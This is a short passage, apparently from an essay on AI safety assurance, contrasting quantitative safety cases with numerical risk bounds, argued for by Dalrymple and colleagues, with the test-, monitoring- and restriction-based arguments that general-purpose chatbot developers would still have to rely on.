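The two approaches are compatible. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a safety case with quantitative guarantees and accept both theoretical and experimental arguments in it. Unlike developers who rely mainly on tests, they want a numerical bound on the risk, which regulators could compare with a limit society has agreed on. Engineers could probably supply such a bound for the charging AI. Nobody yet has a world model from which to calculate one for a general-purpose chatbot, so its developer would have to argue from tests, monitoring and restrictions on use.
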